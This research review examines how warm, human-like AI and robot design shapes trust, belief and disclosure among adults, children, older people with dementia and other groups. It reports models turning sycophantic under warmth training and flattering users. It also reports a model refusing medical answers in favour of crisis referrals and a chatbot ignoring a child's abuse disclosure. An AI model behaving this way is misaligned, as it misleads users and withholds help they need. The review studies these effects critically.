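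Freire and colleagues point out that people can attribute competence to a system without attributing feelings to it, and the difference is large in these ratings. Across all groups, people gave language models an average of 4.60 out of 7 for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, and only 1.75 for emotional ones. The companion video raised both ratings by about half a point compared with the other groups, but it did not raise trust in the models' outputs. People who watched it rated their trust at 4.31, against 4.77 for those who watched the tool video.

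The companion message strengthened people's belief that the AI had a mind, while the tool message was more effective at convincing them that its answers were reliable. A safety rule that restricted only human-like presentation would not address the second effect, even though a plain, professional-looking product with bad information could mislead more people than a chatty one.

People may sometimes trust a chatbot more because they can control it. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders during conversations about stress, a nightmare and a team project. Participants saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported more trust, but they also valued the control, which alone could have increased their trust.

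### Warmer answers and more mistakes

Human-like design can also lead to more false beliefs by causing a chatbot to make more mistakes, even if users' trust in it stays the same.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth has this effect. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version. The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, they added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, a false belief or both.

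| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| Question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the test, so an extra 7.4 points is a substantial increase. Of the three emotions, only sadness had a significant effect on the gap; anger and happiness did not. Sadness is probably also the most common of the three among people who turn to a chatbot for comfort.

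The abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) repeats that range. But none of the four tests had an average increase above 8.6 points on plain questions, so the higher figures can only apply to particular models or conditions.

In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models correctly say that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn this from human writing, in which warm writing often avoids contradicting people. A model that learns to write more warmly may also learn to contradict people less. Agreeing with users even when they are wrong is called sycophancy.

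To check whether any extra training would have made the models worse, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

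### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think the training data caused the decline in reliability. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies reduced reliability about as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, the score of Meta's Llama model fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version.

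The cold models count against this explanation because they were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and did not get consistently worse. The two experiments may have caused different kinds of damage. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and training on the original replies cut Llama's mathematics score from 0.39 to 0.25, while the warm models in the earlier study kept their mathematical ability. The broader damage in Shi and colleagues' experiment could have hidden a more specific effect of warmth.

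A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives more support to the idea that warmth does harm. It used training questions that matched the later tests more closely, and compared replies that were always warm with replies whose tone depended on the task. Always-warm training barely changed the scores on common misconceptions. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it reduced honesty in all three models: from 0.50 to 0.27, from 0.31 to 0.22 and from 0.68 to 0.55. Models trained to match their tone to the task scored higher than the always-warm ones every time, though two of them still scored lower than before training. Warmth may therefore do less harm to a model's knowledge than to how honestly it reports that knowledge.

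Researchers also disagree about the effect of a user's distress. Shi and colleagues put emotional statements before or after factual questions and found that models' honesty under pressure improved but their medical reasoning usually got worse. The untrained Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes recommended a crisis service instead of answering the question. Someone frightened about a drug interaction could get a reply that looks cautious but omits the information they need.

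Using a warm tone selectively may avoid some of these problems. When Shi and colleagues told the model GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time, its score on trivia fell from 0.73 to 0.62. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided that loss. But none of their instructions eliminated sycophancy. Even with the best one, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time in a forced-choice test.

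All five models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the warmth training on a leading model from 2026. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared newer models as released. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly differed in how much they validated users, but both differed significantly from ChatGPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This suggests that validation depends partly on developers' choices, but it does not show whether making one of these models warmer would make it less accurate.

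### Flattery and the belief that a chatbot is impartial

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without human users, so their study cannot show whether anyone would believe the extra errors. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophancy affects people, and one experiment varied human-like style separately.

In that experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts. The conflicts came from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's readers. The reply sounded either like a machine or like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you".

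People who read a reply that took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and were 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The friendly style affected neither judgement, but it did affect moral trust, the belief that the chatbot has integrity and means well. The table shows what the published regression implies if its baseline was the machine-like, disagreeing reply, as the reported averages suggest.

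| Moral trust compared with the baseline (scale 0 to 7) | Machine-like style | Friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Reply disagreed with the user | 0 | +0.41 |
| Reply took the user's side | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Siding with the user increased moral trust in a machine-like chatbot but not in a friendly one. If this result is replicated, a designer could use a friendly tone to make honest disagreement easier to accept. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the participants were reading about someone else's quarrel.

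In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots over eight rounds. One chatbot flattered users, while the other was instructed to treat their actions as unreasonable and unjustified. People who used the flattering chatbot were 1.0 point more convinced that they had been right and 0.5 points less willing to make amends than those who used the other. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The effect of flattery would probably be smaller in a comparison with a neutral adviser.

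Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in *Science*. Participants called the flattering chatbot objective and fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Mistaking flattery for impartial judgment seems more dangerous than simply enjoying it, because people who know that a friend always takes their side can allow for it. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor a statement that the reply came from an AI removed the flattery's effect, so a rule requiring chatbots to sound less human would not solve this problem.

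Cheng and colleagues also examined whether personality, age, attitudes to AI or other traits made people more susceptible, and found none that did. They conclude that anyone can be affected. That is a fair reading of their data, but they did not recruit people who were ill, isolated or delusional. Such people might respond more strongly, or might be harmed more by a response of the same size.

### People who follow a machine into error

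*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes the best-known demonstration of overtrust in a robot. A robot first led each participant to a room. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

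People followed the robot even though it was a wheeled machine with lit-up arms and had no face or cute body. Its apparent role as an emergency guide may have been enough. The experiment did not compare it with a more human-like robot, and some participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

More recent experiments measure the same behaviour with answers on a screen. In a follow-up to their video study, Chen, Kim and colleagues gave 604 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. For example, when the question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, Theta replied that diving there is possible and then that it is completely banned.

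The companion video again strengthened participants' belief that systems like Theta have mental capacities, but the videos had no significant overall effect on how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. They did so about 75% of the time overall, 77% after the companion video and 74% after the tool video.

Contradictions made people more careful. They agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones, and the machine video reduced agreement with inconsistent answers to 57%. Describing a chatbot as a machine may therefore help people notice a bad explanation, but it offers little protection when a wrong answer is coherent, as language models' answers usually are.

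Expressing doubt in the first person is human-like, but it seems to have made people more cautious in one experiment. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not significant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists confident phrasing and expressions of empathy among the features of language models that can contribute to overreliance. A rule against saying "I" could remove a useful way of expressing doubt without reducing confident phrasing.

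### Calibration with numbers

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy justifies. In the Theta experiment, the system was right 50% of the time and people followed it 75% of the time, so they relied on it too much. They also failed to tell good answers from bad. They accepted an estimated 71% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong answers fitted what they already believed. With two options per question, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so their own accuracy was roughly

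$$0.5 \times 0.71 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.80) \approx 0.46.$$

They would have done slightly better by tossing a coin.

The same habits would have different consequences with a better system. The next table applies these acceptance rates to systems of different accuracy.

| System accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | Correct answers rejected, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 15 |
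| 75% | 20 | 22 |
| 95% | 4 | 28 |

If a system were right 75% of the time, people would follow it about 73% of the time. Although these rates nearly match, out of every 100 answers people would accept 20 wrong ones and reject 22 correct ones. If the system were right 95% of the time, their main mistake would be trusting it too little. Real users would probably adjust as they got to know a system, but only if they found out which answers had been wrong, and someone who asks about a rare illness may never find out.

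The share of answers that mislead a user is the share that are wrong multiplied by the share of those wrong answers the user accepts. This calculation also connects the experiments on trust with those on warmth. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) similarly multiplies how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often those answers are wrong.

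Suppose a chatbot gets 15% of its answers wrong and its users accept 80% of those errors, as Theta's users did. They would accept 12 wrong answers per 100. If warmth training raises the error rate by 7.4 points, they would accept 18. If users also say they are sad and the increase grows to 11.9 points, they would accept between 21 and 22. These figures combine experiments on different models and questions, so they are only an illustration. A trust questionnaire would show no change in these users, even though they accepted nearly twice as many false answers.

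## Studies with children, older people and people with cognitive impairments

The people who accepted most of Theta's wrong answers were adults who could complete an online survey and knew that an AI had written the text. Children and people with dementia may respond more strongly or less strongly. A five-year-old who doesn't know how a machine produces speech has little reason to doubt that it thinks and cares. But the child may also worry less than an adult about looking bad, and would then gain less from a listener who doesn't judge.

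Researchers have often tested children, mostly in single sessions. They have also run trials with people who have dementia, but these measured mood and agitation far more often than disclosure or belief. They have done very little research on people with intellectual disabilities.

### Secrets and bullying

Cindy Bethel, a roboticist at Mississippi State University, studies whether robots could interview children about abuse and other sensitive experiences. Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) describes experiments from the 1990s in which prolonged suggestive questioning by human interviewers led more than half of four- to six-year-olds to recall details of things that had never happened. A robot could keep to neutral wording, but it could also plant a false memory if its script were badly written.

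In an early experiment, children aged four to six played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a humanoid robot. The lead investigator told each child a secret and asked them not to share it. During a break in the game, the children were asked five questions meant to draw the secret out. They were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed about the same amount of prompting with each. The secret was the investigator's, though, so the children risked much less by telling it than they would by revealing something about a parent.

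In *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying*, Bethel and colleagues (2016) asked children about their own experiences. A robot interviewed 30 children aged 8 to 12, and a person interviewed another 30. There were few significant differences between the two groups' answers. Children were more likely to tell the robot that pupils at their school got teased about their looks, but one such result among many questions could easily be due to chance, and it concerns other children. Only nine of the 60 said that someone had bullied them in the past month. Even a split of six telling the robot and three telling the person could easily be due to chance.

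*User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) reports on a larger project with a better design. It covers 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17. The interviewer was either a person in their early twenties or one of three humanoid robots, including a Nao. Two researchers in another room chose every line, which the robot spoke or the person read from a hidden teleprompter. The human and robot interviewers therefore used the same wording, unlike the form and the virtual human in the first study of soldiers' trauma symptoms.

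Henkel and colleagues left the children's accounts of bullying for a later paper, and reported what the children thought of the interviewer.

| What children said about the interviewer | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Could talk to them about things they could not tell others | 38% | 55% |
| Understood how the child felt | 85% | 63% |
| Could give helpful advice | 98% | 85% |
| Did not like the child | 2% | 29% |

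The first row gives weak support for robot interviewers. The difference of 17 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 33, and the published test was not significant (*p* = 0.09). The row also records only what children thought they could say. Children who met a robot were significantly more likely to mention that it would keep things private or would not judge them (*p* = 0.01). They did not think it understood them better, so if robots do turn out to get more disclosure, feeling understood is unlikely to be the reason.

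One child held back because "it's a robot and I don't know where it was going to". The worry was sensible, since researchers were following every interview through cameras and microphones. They had told the children about the recording, but some children apparently still thought that what they told the robot was private.

*Robot-Mediated Interviews*, a University of Hertfordshire study, compared a child-sized robot called KASPAR with an adult as interviewers. Each of 21 children aged seven to nine talked to both about a special event at school and behaved much the same with each. In a later field trial, an educational psychologist used the system to interview children and thought it could be useful with further development.

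All of these interviewers asked direct questions. Children often disclose harm in other ways, by mentioning it in passing, attributing it to a friend, or saying it and taking it back. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) gives the example of a girl who asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and adds that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry at her mistakes. The chatbot helps only with the homework. A friendlier design might lead her to mention her arm sooner, but this would benefit her only if the system recognised what she had said and got her to someone who could help.

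### A small robot asks about wellbeing

In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022), Abbasi and colleagues at Cambridge tested a Nao robot as an interviewer with 28 children aged 8 to 13. The children and their parents filled in an online questionnaire about the child's anxiety and low mood. In a 45-minute session, the robot then asked the child about happy and sad memories, read out 13 questions about mood, showed pictures to discuss, and asked the anxiety and low-mood questions again.

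The researchers sorted the children into three groups by their answers to the 13 mood questions. Children with the most symptoms gave the robot more negative answers than they had given online, while those with the fewest gave it more positive ones. Abbasi and colleagues concluded that the robot was the most suitable of the three methods for spotting problems. In the university's account, Sarah Collins (2022) suggests the robot may have let troubled children reveal their true feelings.

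There is a duller explanation. The robot also asked the questions that the researchers used to sort the children. Suppose that a child's answers to the robot reflect their usual state, *T*, plus something particular to that session, *S*, such as a bad morning. The online answers reflect *T* plus some other disturbance, *E*. The gap between the two is

$$(T + S) - (T + E) = S - E.$$

Sorting children by what they told the robot tends to put those with a high *S* in the top group and those with a low *S* in the bottom group, while there is no reason to expect *E* to differ between the groups. The top group will therefore look more troubled with the robot than online, and the bottom group less troubled, even if the robot had no effect on how honest the children were. Sorting the children by their parents' answers would have avoided this problem.

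A later analysis, *Robotising Psychometrics* (Abbasi, Ford and colleagues, 2024), makes the honesty explanation look even weaker. It used data from 36 children in the enlarged study. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average answer was 0.53 to the robot and 0.56 on the online form, so they did not report more symptoms to the robot. The soldiers did report more to the virtual human than on a form, but they had careers to protect, whereas these children had volunteered for a study with their parents' consent.

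Collins also reports that some children told the robot things they had not shared on the questionnaire or in person. The robot asked open questions about memories, while the questionnaire used tick-boxes, so the robot's questions may have encouraged disclosure more than its body did. Abbasi suggests that children feel they will not get into trouble for telling such a robot secrets. A parent and members of the research team watched the sessions from the next room.

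In a follow-up, *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions*, Abbasi, Laban and colleagues (2024) had 40 other children talk to a Nao robot by video call three times, at least a week apart. The children's opinion of the robot stayed the same or improved, and girls rated it higher as a confidante than boys did. The study did not compare the robot with a human interviewer.

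### A machine that thinks but does not feel

Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, had 119 children aged four to eight make up a story with a partner. The partner was an AI speaking through a loudspeaker, an adult in the room, or a hidden adult whom the child could only hear. The children clearly distinguished the AI from the adult they could see, but less sharply from the hidden adult. They relied on the partner's words and manner of speaking to judge how human it was.

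Without the hidden adult, the experiment would have shown a large gap between people and AI, much of it due to one partner having a visible body. Because a voice assistant has no body, a child has to rely more on its speech to tell what it is.

*Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that children thought the AI had some ability to think and act but was less able to experience things than the visible adult. Children in a study of German primary schools by Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer (2026) made similar distinctions. A child might think that a chatbot understands instructions but cannot feel pain, and asking whether the chatbot is "real" would miss most distinctions of this kind.

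*The minds of machines* (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Nao robot. The children attributed senses, feelings, thoughts and some moral standing to the machines. Younger children did this more than older ones, and the answers differed between the three machines.

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) looked at how a parent's presence might affect such beliefs. They had 23 children aged five and six tell stories with an animated red panda called Fluffo, with a parent, and with both. The children attributed less of a mind to Fluffo than to their parents, but gave it fairly high scores for perceiving and knowing things. Children who thought it had more of a mind did not talk with it more. When alone with Fluffo, children who credited it with stronger senses showed more activity in a brain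 region involved in thinking about other minds, but they showed less when a parent joined in.

This might mean that a parent helps a child make sense of a strange companion. However, the session with parent, child and Fluffo together always came last, when the children were already used to Fluffo, and only 18 children gave usable brain recordings.

Children also have a more practical misunderstanding about what machines share with each other. In one set of experiments, adults understood that two AI devices, unlike two people, might have the same "beliefs". Children aged three to eight treated two devices like two people, and by the age of five they expected each device to have its own beliefs. A child who thinks this way could tell the bedroom speaker something without expecting the kitchen speaker, on the same family account, to have access to it.

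### Trusted to help, less trusted with secrets

Most of the children in Rosada and Krämer's study thought the chatbot genuinely wanted to help them. Many also trusted it to solve problems and answer truthfully, but they were less confident that it could keep a secret. Similarly, in an earlier survey of children aged six to ten, 65% thought an AI assistant could be a friend, while 41% would trust one with a secret.

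Children who doubt that the chatbot would keep a secret may not understand data collection. They may think it would tell a parent or teacher, as a sibling might. Either way, their doubts protect them only from some harms. A child who tells the chatbot nothing private can still believe a wrong answer, and thinking that the chatbot wants to help gives the child a reason to believe it.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested whether children and adults go along with robots that give wrong answers. They adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after others had deliberately given the same wrong answer, and used three Nao robots to give the wrong answers. Adults went along with a group of people but resisted the robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of their answers right when alone and 75% with the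 robots present. When the robots were present, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched what the robots had said.

The experiment tested adults and children with the same robots, so it is among the best evidence that findings from adults can understate the effect on children. But it did not test whether a group of human children would have had more influence than the robots, and it did not vary how cute or human the robots looked. Some children may have known the right answer and given the wrong one to fit in, so their answers don't necessarily show that the robots changed what they believed.

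Children can take account of whether a machine has been right. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* reports an experiment from Concordia University in which children watched a video of a woman and a Nao robot naming familiar objects. Three-year-olds had no preference between a competent robot and an incompetent woman, but five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot. Preferring the more accurate source is good judgment when a child can check the answers, but a child who asks a chatbot about a medicine cannot check and may rely on how friendly it seems.

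A robot can also gain a child's trust by seeming to need the child. Flanagan (2026), in *Can You Help Me*, found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help. They also felt closer to a robot that asked for help with an emotion than to one that only disclosed the emotion. Adults who helped the small camera robot Boxie said they did so because it asked, but nobody measured whether they trusted it more. A company that wants children to trust its robot may therefore have more success if the robot asks for comfort than if it offers comfort.

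### Teenagers and a chatbot that cares

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents two chatbot conversations about a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used phrases such as "I care" and "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it said that AI has no feelings and gave advice in a more informational tone. Of the adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the plain one. Among parents, the figures were 53% and 29%.

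| Adolescents' average rating (1 to 5) | Warm chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

In the large study by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, making a chatbot human-like and sociable did not increase adults' trust overall. Age might explain the difference from the adolescents' results, but so might the method. The adolescents read both transcripts one after the other, which invites comparison, while each adult chatted with one version and then had money at stake.

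Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both chatbots about equally helpful (*p* = 0.082). The averages contradict this, since the gap in helpfulness is larger than the significant gap in trust. The standard deviations were 1.04 and 1.14. Even if the two ratings had been perfectly opposed, which would make the difference as uncertain as possible, a simple paired test on about 280 adolescents would give

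$$t = \frac{0.41}{(1.04 + 1.14)/\sqrt{280}} \approx 3.1,$$

well above the usual threshold of about 2. The published test also adjusted for background characteristics, which may have obscured the difference. A plain style could therefore have a cost in perceived helpfulness as well as a benefit in reduced attachment, and the researchers' conclusion hides this.

Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. Kim and colleagues describe the first group as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but its mean anxiety score was 51.3, on a scale where the average young person scores 50. The roughly 35 adolescents who preferred the plain chatbot were calmer than average, with a mean of 44.9. The result fits the idea that unhappy teenagers are more drawn to warmth, but most of those who preferred the warm chatbot were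 probably fairly ordinary.

### What 35 studies add

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of people under 18 who used chatbots based on language models. Twenty of the studies described children forming social ties with chatbots, as friends, teachers, playmates or, in one case, romantic partners. In three, children disclosed intimate matters, including family conflicts and suicidal thoughts. Eight described what the review calls dual consciousness, in which children know that people programmed the chatbot but still treat it like a person, for example by asking its favourite colour. Children also explained breakdowns in human terms, such as by saying that a chatbot that didn't respond was tired, hungry or scared.

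In ten studies, children socially engaged with characters that did not look human, such as an emu, a penguin and a tree. Jayathilake and Ma infer that conversation alone is enough to make children anthropomorphise. But many of these characters had cartoon faces, voices or movements, so the studies cannot separate the effect of conversation from that of cute design. They do support the narrower conclusion that replacing a human face with an animal's will not stop children from treating a chatbot as a companion.

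The review also claims that some responses are specific to certain stages of development. For example, it reports romantic attachment and deliberate abuse of the chatbot only in adolescence, but both findings rest on the same single study. Intimate disclosure is absent among the youngest children, but hardly any of the studies included children under six. Jayathilake and Ma worry that young children lack the protection of dual consciousness, yet their table lists parts of it at that age, including the idea that a chatbot is made by humans but can think for itself.

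Only three of the 35 studies were purely quantitative, and most lasted a single session or a few short ones. The review usefully catalogues how children behave with chatbots, but it does not estimate how common any of this behaviour is or how much of it results from human-like design.

### Comfort from a robotic seal

Paro is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal, with white fur and large dark eyes. It moves when someone strokes it and cries like a seal, but it doesn't talk. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, chose an animal that few people know well so that users would not compare it with a real pet and find it disappointing.

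The largest trial, by Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017), involved 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some facilities gave residents 15-minute sessions with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, others used a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest provided their usual care. In video recordings, residents given the working Paro looked at it and talked to it more than residents given the switched-off version did. The working Paro also increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups. Both versions made residents more likely to show some emotion.

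The switched-off seal is a much better comparison than usual care because it has the same fur, face and weight as the active one. The trial suggests that movement and sound get people to respond more, while having something soft to hold provides a good part of the comfort. A later economic analysis of the trial found that the switched-off version was slightly better value for money.

Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) ran a smaller trial with 40 residents of a care home in New Zealand. Over 12 weeks, residents who had sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who did other activities. Residents also talked to Paro and touched it more than they did the home's dog.

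Neither trial measured how personal the speech to Paro was, so it may not have been self-disclosure. Talking to Paro also carries little privacy risk, because Paro cannot discuss what it hears and makes no transcript when a resident talks about a dead husband. The same words spoken to a companion that converses, remembers and connects to the internet could end up in a company's records.

ElliQ, one such companion, is a table-top device for older people who live alone. It has a screen and a lamp-like head that lights up and turns but has no face. It starts conversations, suggests activities and gives reminders. In 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging, which had given ElliQ to hundreds of residents, reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. There was no comparison group, and people who felt lonely when they signed up might have improved anyway. Those who disliked the device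 may also have stopped using it before anyone asked about their loneliness. The figure shows that many users were pleased, but it cannot show how much loneliness ElliQ relieved or whether its personality mattered.

### Does comfort depend on a mistake?

Some people with dementia enjoy Paro while knowing it is a machine. Others treat it as a living animal, and some seem to go back and forth. The trials compared residents by the treatment they received, so they do not show whether those who thought Paro was alive got more comfort from it.

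The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that robot pets are objectionable because people must be mistaken about what the robots are to get the comfort of a relationship from them, since a robot cannot care about its owner. Sparrow thinks this mistake is bad for people even when it is pleasant, because a good life includes seeing the world accurately. Amanda and Noel Sharkey write in *Granny and the Robots* (2012) that giving older adults toy-like robots may infantilise them, though they also think robots could make some people less isolated.

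One reply is that people can enjoy a relationship with a machine without being mistaken about it. Someone who cries at a film still knows that the characters are invented. Children who explain that a chatbot is a program and then ask for its favourite colour seem to do something similar. This reply holds only for residents who know that Paro is a robot.

Another reply is that dementia care already involves lying. If a woman with dementia asks for her husband, who died years ago, telling her the truth can make her grieve as though for the first time, and an hour later she may ask again. Ian James and colleagues (2006) found that nearly all the care staff they surveyed sometimes lied to residents, usually to spare them distress. If such lies can be justified, it seems odd to object when a resident believes a robot seal is alive and nobody has told her that it is.

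Staff often lie to people with dementia, but this does not show that they should. Anna Day and colleagues (2011) asked people with dementia for their views. Participants tended to find lies acceptable when told in their best interests, but also thought it could be hurtful to know that someone had lied to them. They were well enough to be interviewed, and may have wanted different things later in their illness.

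The dispute is partly about what counts as deception. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argue that deception requires an intention to create a false belief, so a care home that introduces Paro as a robot has not deceived a resident who later takes it for an animal. By the same definition, a staff member who tells the resident that the seal is hungry has deceived them. Sparrow argues that the resident's mistake is itself the harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

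Paro raises this problem only mildly because the seal can't talk. A resident who asks whether it loves her gets a cry and a movement of the head. A talking companion has to reply in words, and one designed to be warm could tell her that it does. Evidence that Paro comforts people therefore gives little support for using a talking companion that claims to have feelings. A useful study would record each week whether each resident thinks the companion is alive, and test whether those who know it is a machine benefit just as much. If they do, there is much less reason to leave residents mistaken.

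### Autism and intellectual disability

Many robots for autistic children aim to teach social skills, so studies measure attention, imitation or eye contact and provide little evidence about what the children confide or believe. In their contribution to *Social Robots in the Wild* (2021), Alyssa Alcorn and colleagues report interviews with educators about how humanoid robots might be used with autistic pupils in England, so the findings don't show how the pupils would respond.

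Rebekah White and Anna Remington (2019) surveyed autistic and non-autistic adults and found that attributing feelings or personalities to objects was common among the autistic participants, and perhaps more common than among the others. People sometimes assume that autistic people are less inclined to do this. The survey asked volunteers about everyday objects and did not measure how they respond to chatbots, but it gives no reason to think that autistic people are immune to human-like design.

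There is even less evidence on people with intellectual disabilities. Studies of Paro with adults who have severe intellectual disabilities have looked at mood and alertness in a handful of people at a time. A tendency to say yes, already known from interviews conducted by humans, may matter more. Carol Sigelman and colleagues reported in *When in doubt, say yes* (1981) that people with intellectual disabilities often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. A friendly machine that asks yes-or-no questions could collect many such answers, which a study could mistake for disclosures. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a human-like or cute interviewer strengthens this tendency.

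### Who discloses more, and who believes more

Almost none of these studies compared a vulnerable group with healthy adults using the same machine. Vollmer's experiment did, and found that children went along with robots that adults resisted. No equivalent study exists for disclosure, so nobody knows whether a cute robot leads children to disclose more than adults do.

| Group | Disclosure | Belief |
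|---|---|---|
| Children up to about 7 | As likely to tell a secret to a robot as to an adult, in one experiment | Attribute more feelings and thoughts to machines than older children do |
| Children of about 8 to 12 | Little difference between a robot and a person or online form | Often trust a chatbot's help and truthfulness, less its secrecy |
| Adolescents | Some expect to tell a robot more; no published comparison of what they told it | Rate a warm chatbot as more trustworthy |
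| People with dementia | Talk more to a moving seal than to a still one; how personal the talk is remains unmeasured | Some think the seal is alive; the share is unknown |
| Autistic people | Little evidence | Often personify everyday objects; little evidence on chatbots |
| People with intellectual disabilities | Almost no evidence, with a risk of false agreement | Almost no evidence |

The evidence that children are more easily influenced is therefore stronger for belief than for disclosure. Many children in Rosada and Krämer's study believed a chatbot's answers but doubted that it keeps secrets. Children in the bullying interviews were less likely to think that a robot understood their feelings, but were no less willing, and perhaps more willing, to tell it what they could not tell other people. Teaching children that a chatbot has no feelings might correct a false belief without making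 them more careful about what they say to it.

What people with dementia disclose to a device may not depend on what they believe about it. A resident can talk to Paro, a robotic seal, all afternoon whether or not she thinks it is alive, and she may find it soothing without holding any belief about it. If she talks the same way to a connected device, her risk depends on where the recording goes, which she may be unable to understand or remember even after a careful explanation.

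## Trials and follow-up studies lasting weeks or months

The Paro trials lasted ten or twelve weeks, but they do not show whether any resident came to need the seal. A twenty-minute session cannot show emotional dependence, because the user has had no time to stop calling friends and loses nothing when the experiment ends. A chatbot is also most novel in the first session, so researchers cannot tell from that session who will be bored within a week and who will still be using it in a year.

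Another problem with longer studies is that people choose how much to use the system. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours a night probably differed from a five-minute user before either of them opened the app. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researchers assigned. If researchers randomly assign the chatbot's voice but let people choose their hours, they can test the effect of the voice, but they can only show whether hours of use are correlated with an outcome.

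### A month of text or voice

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three types of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Others got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Altogether, the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

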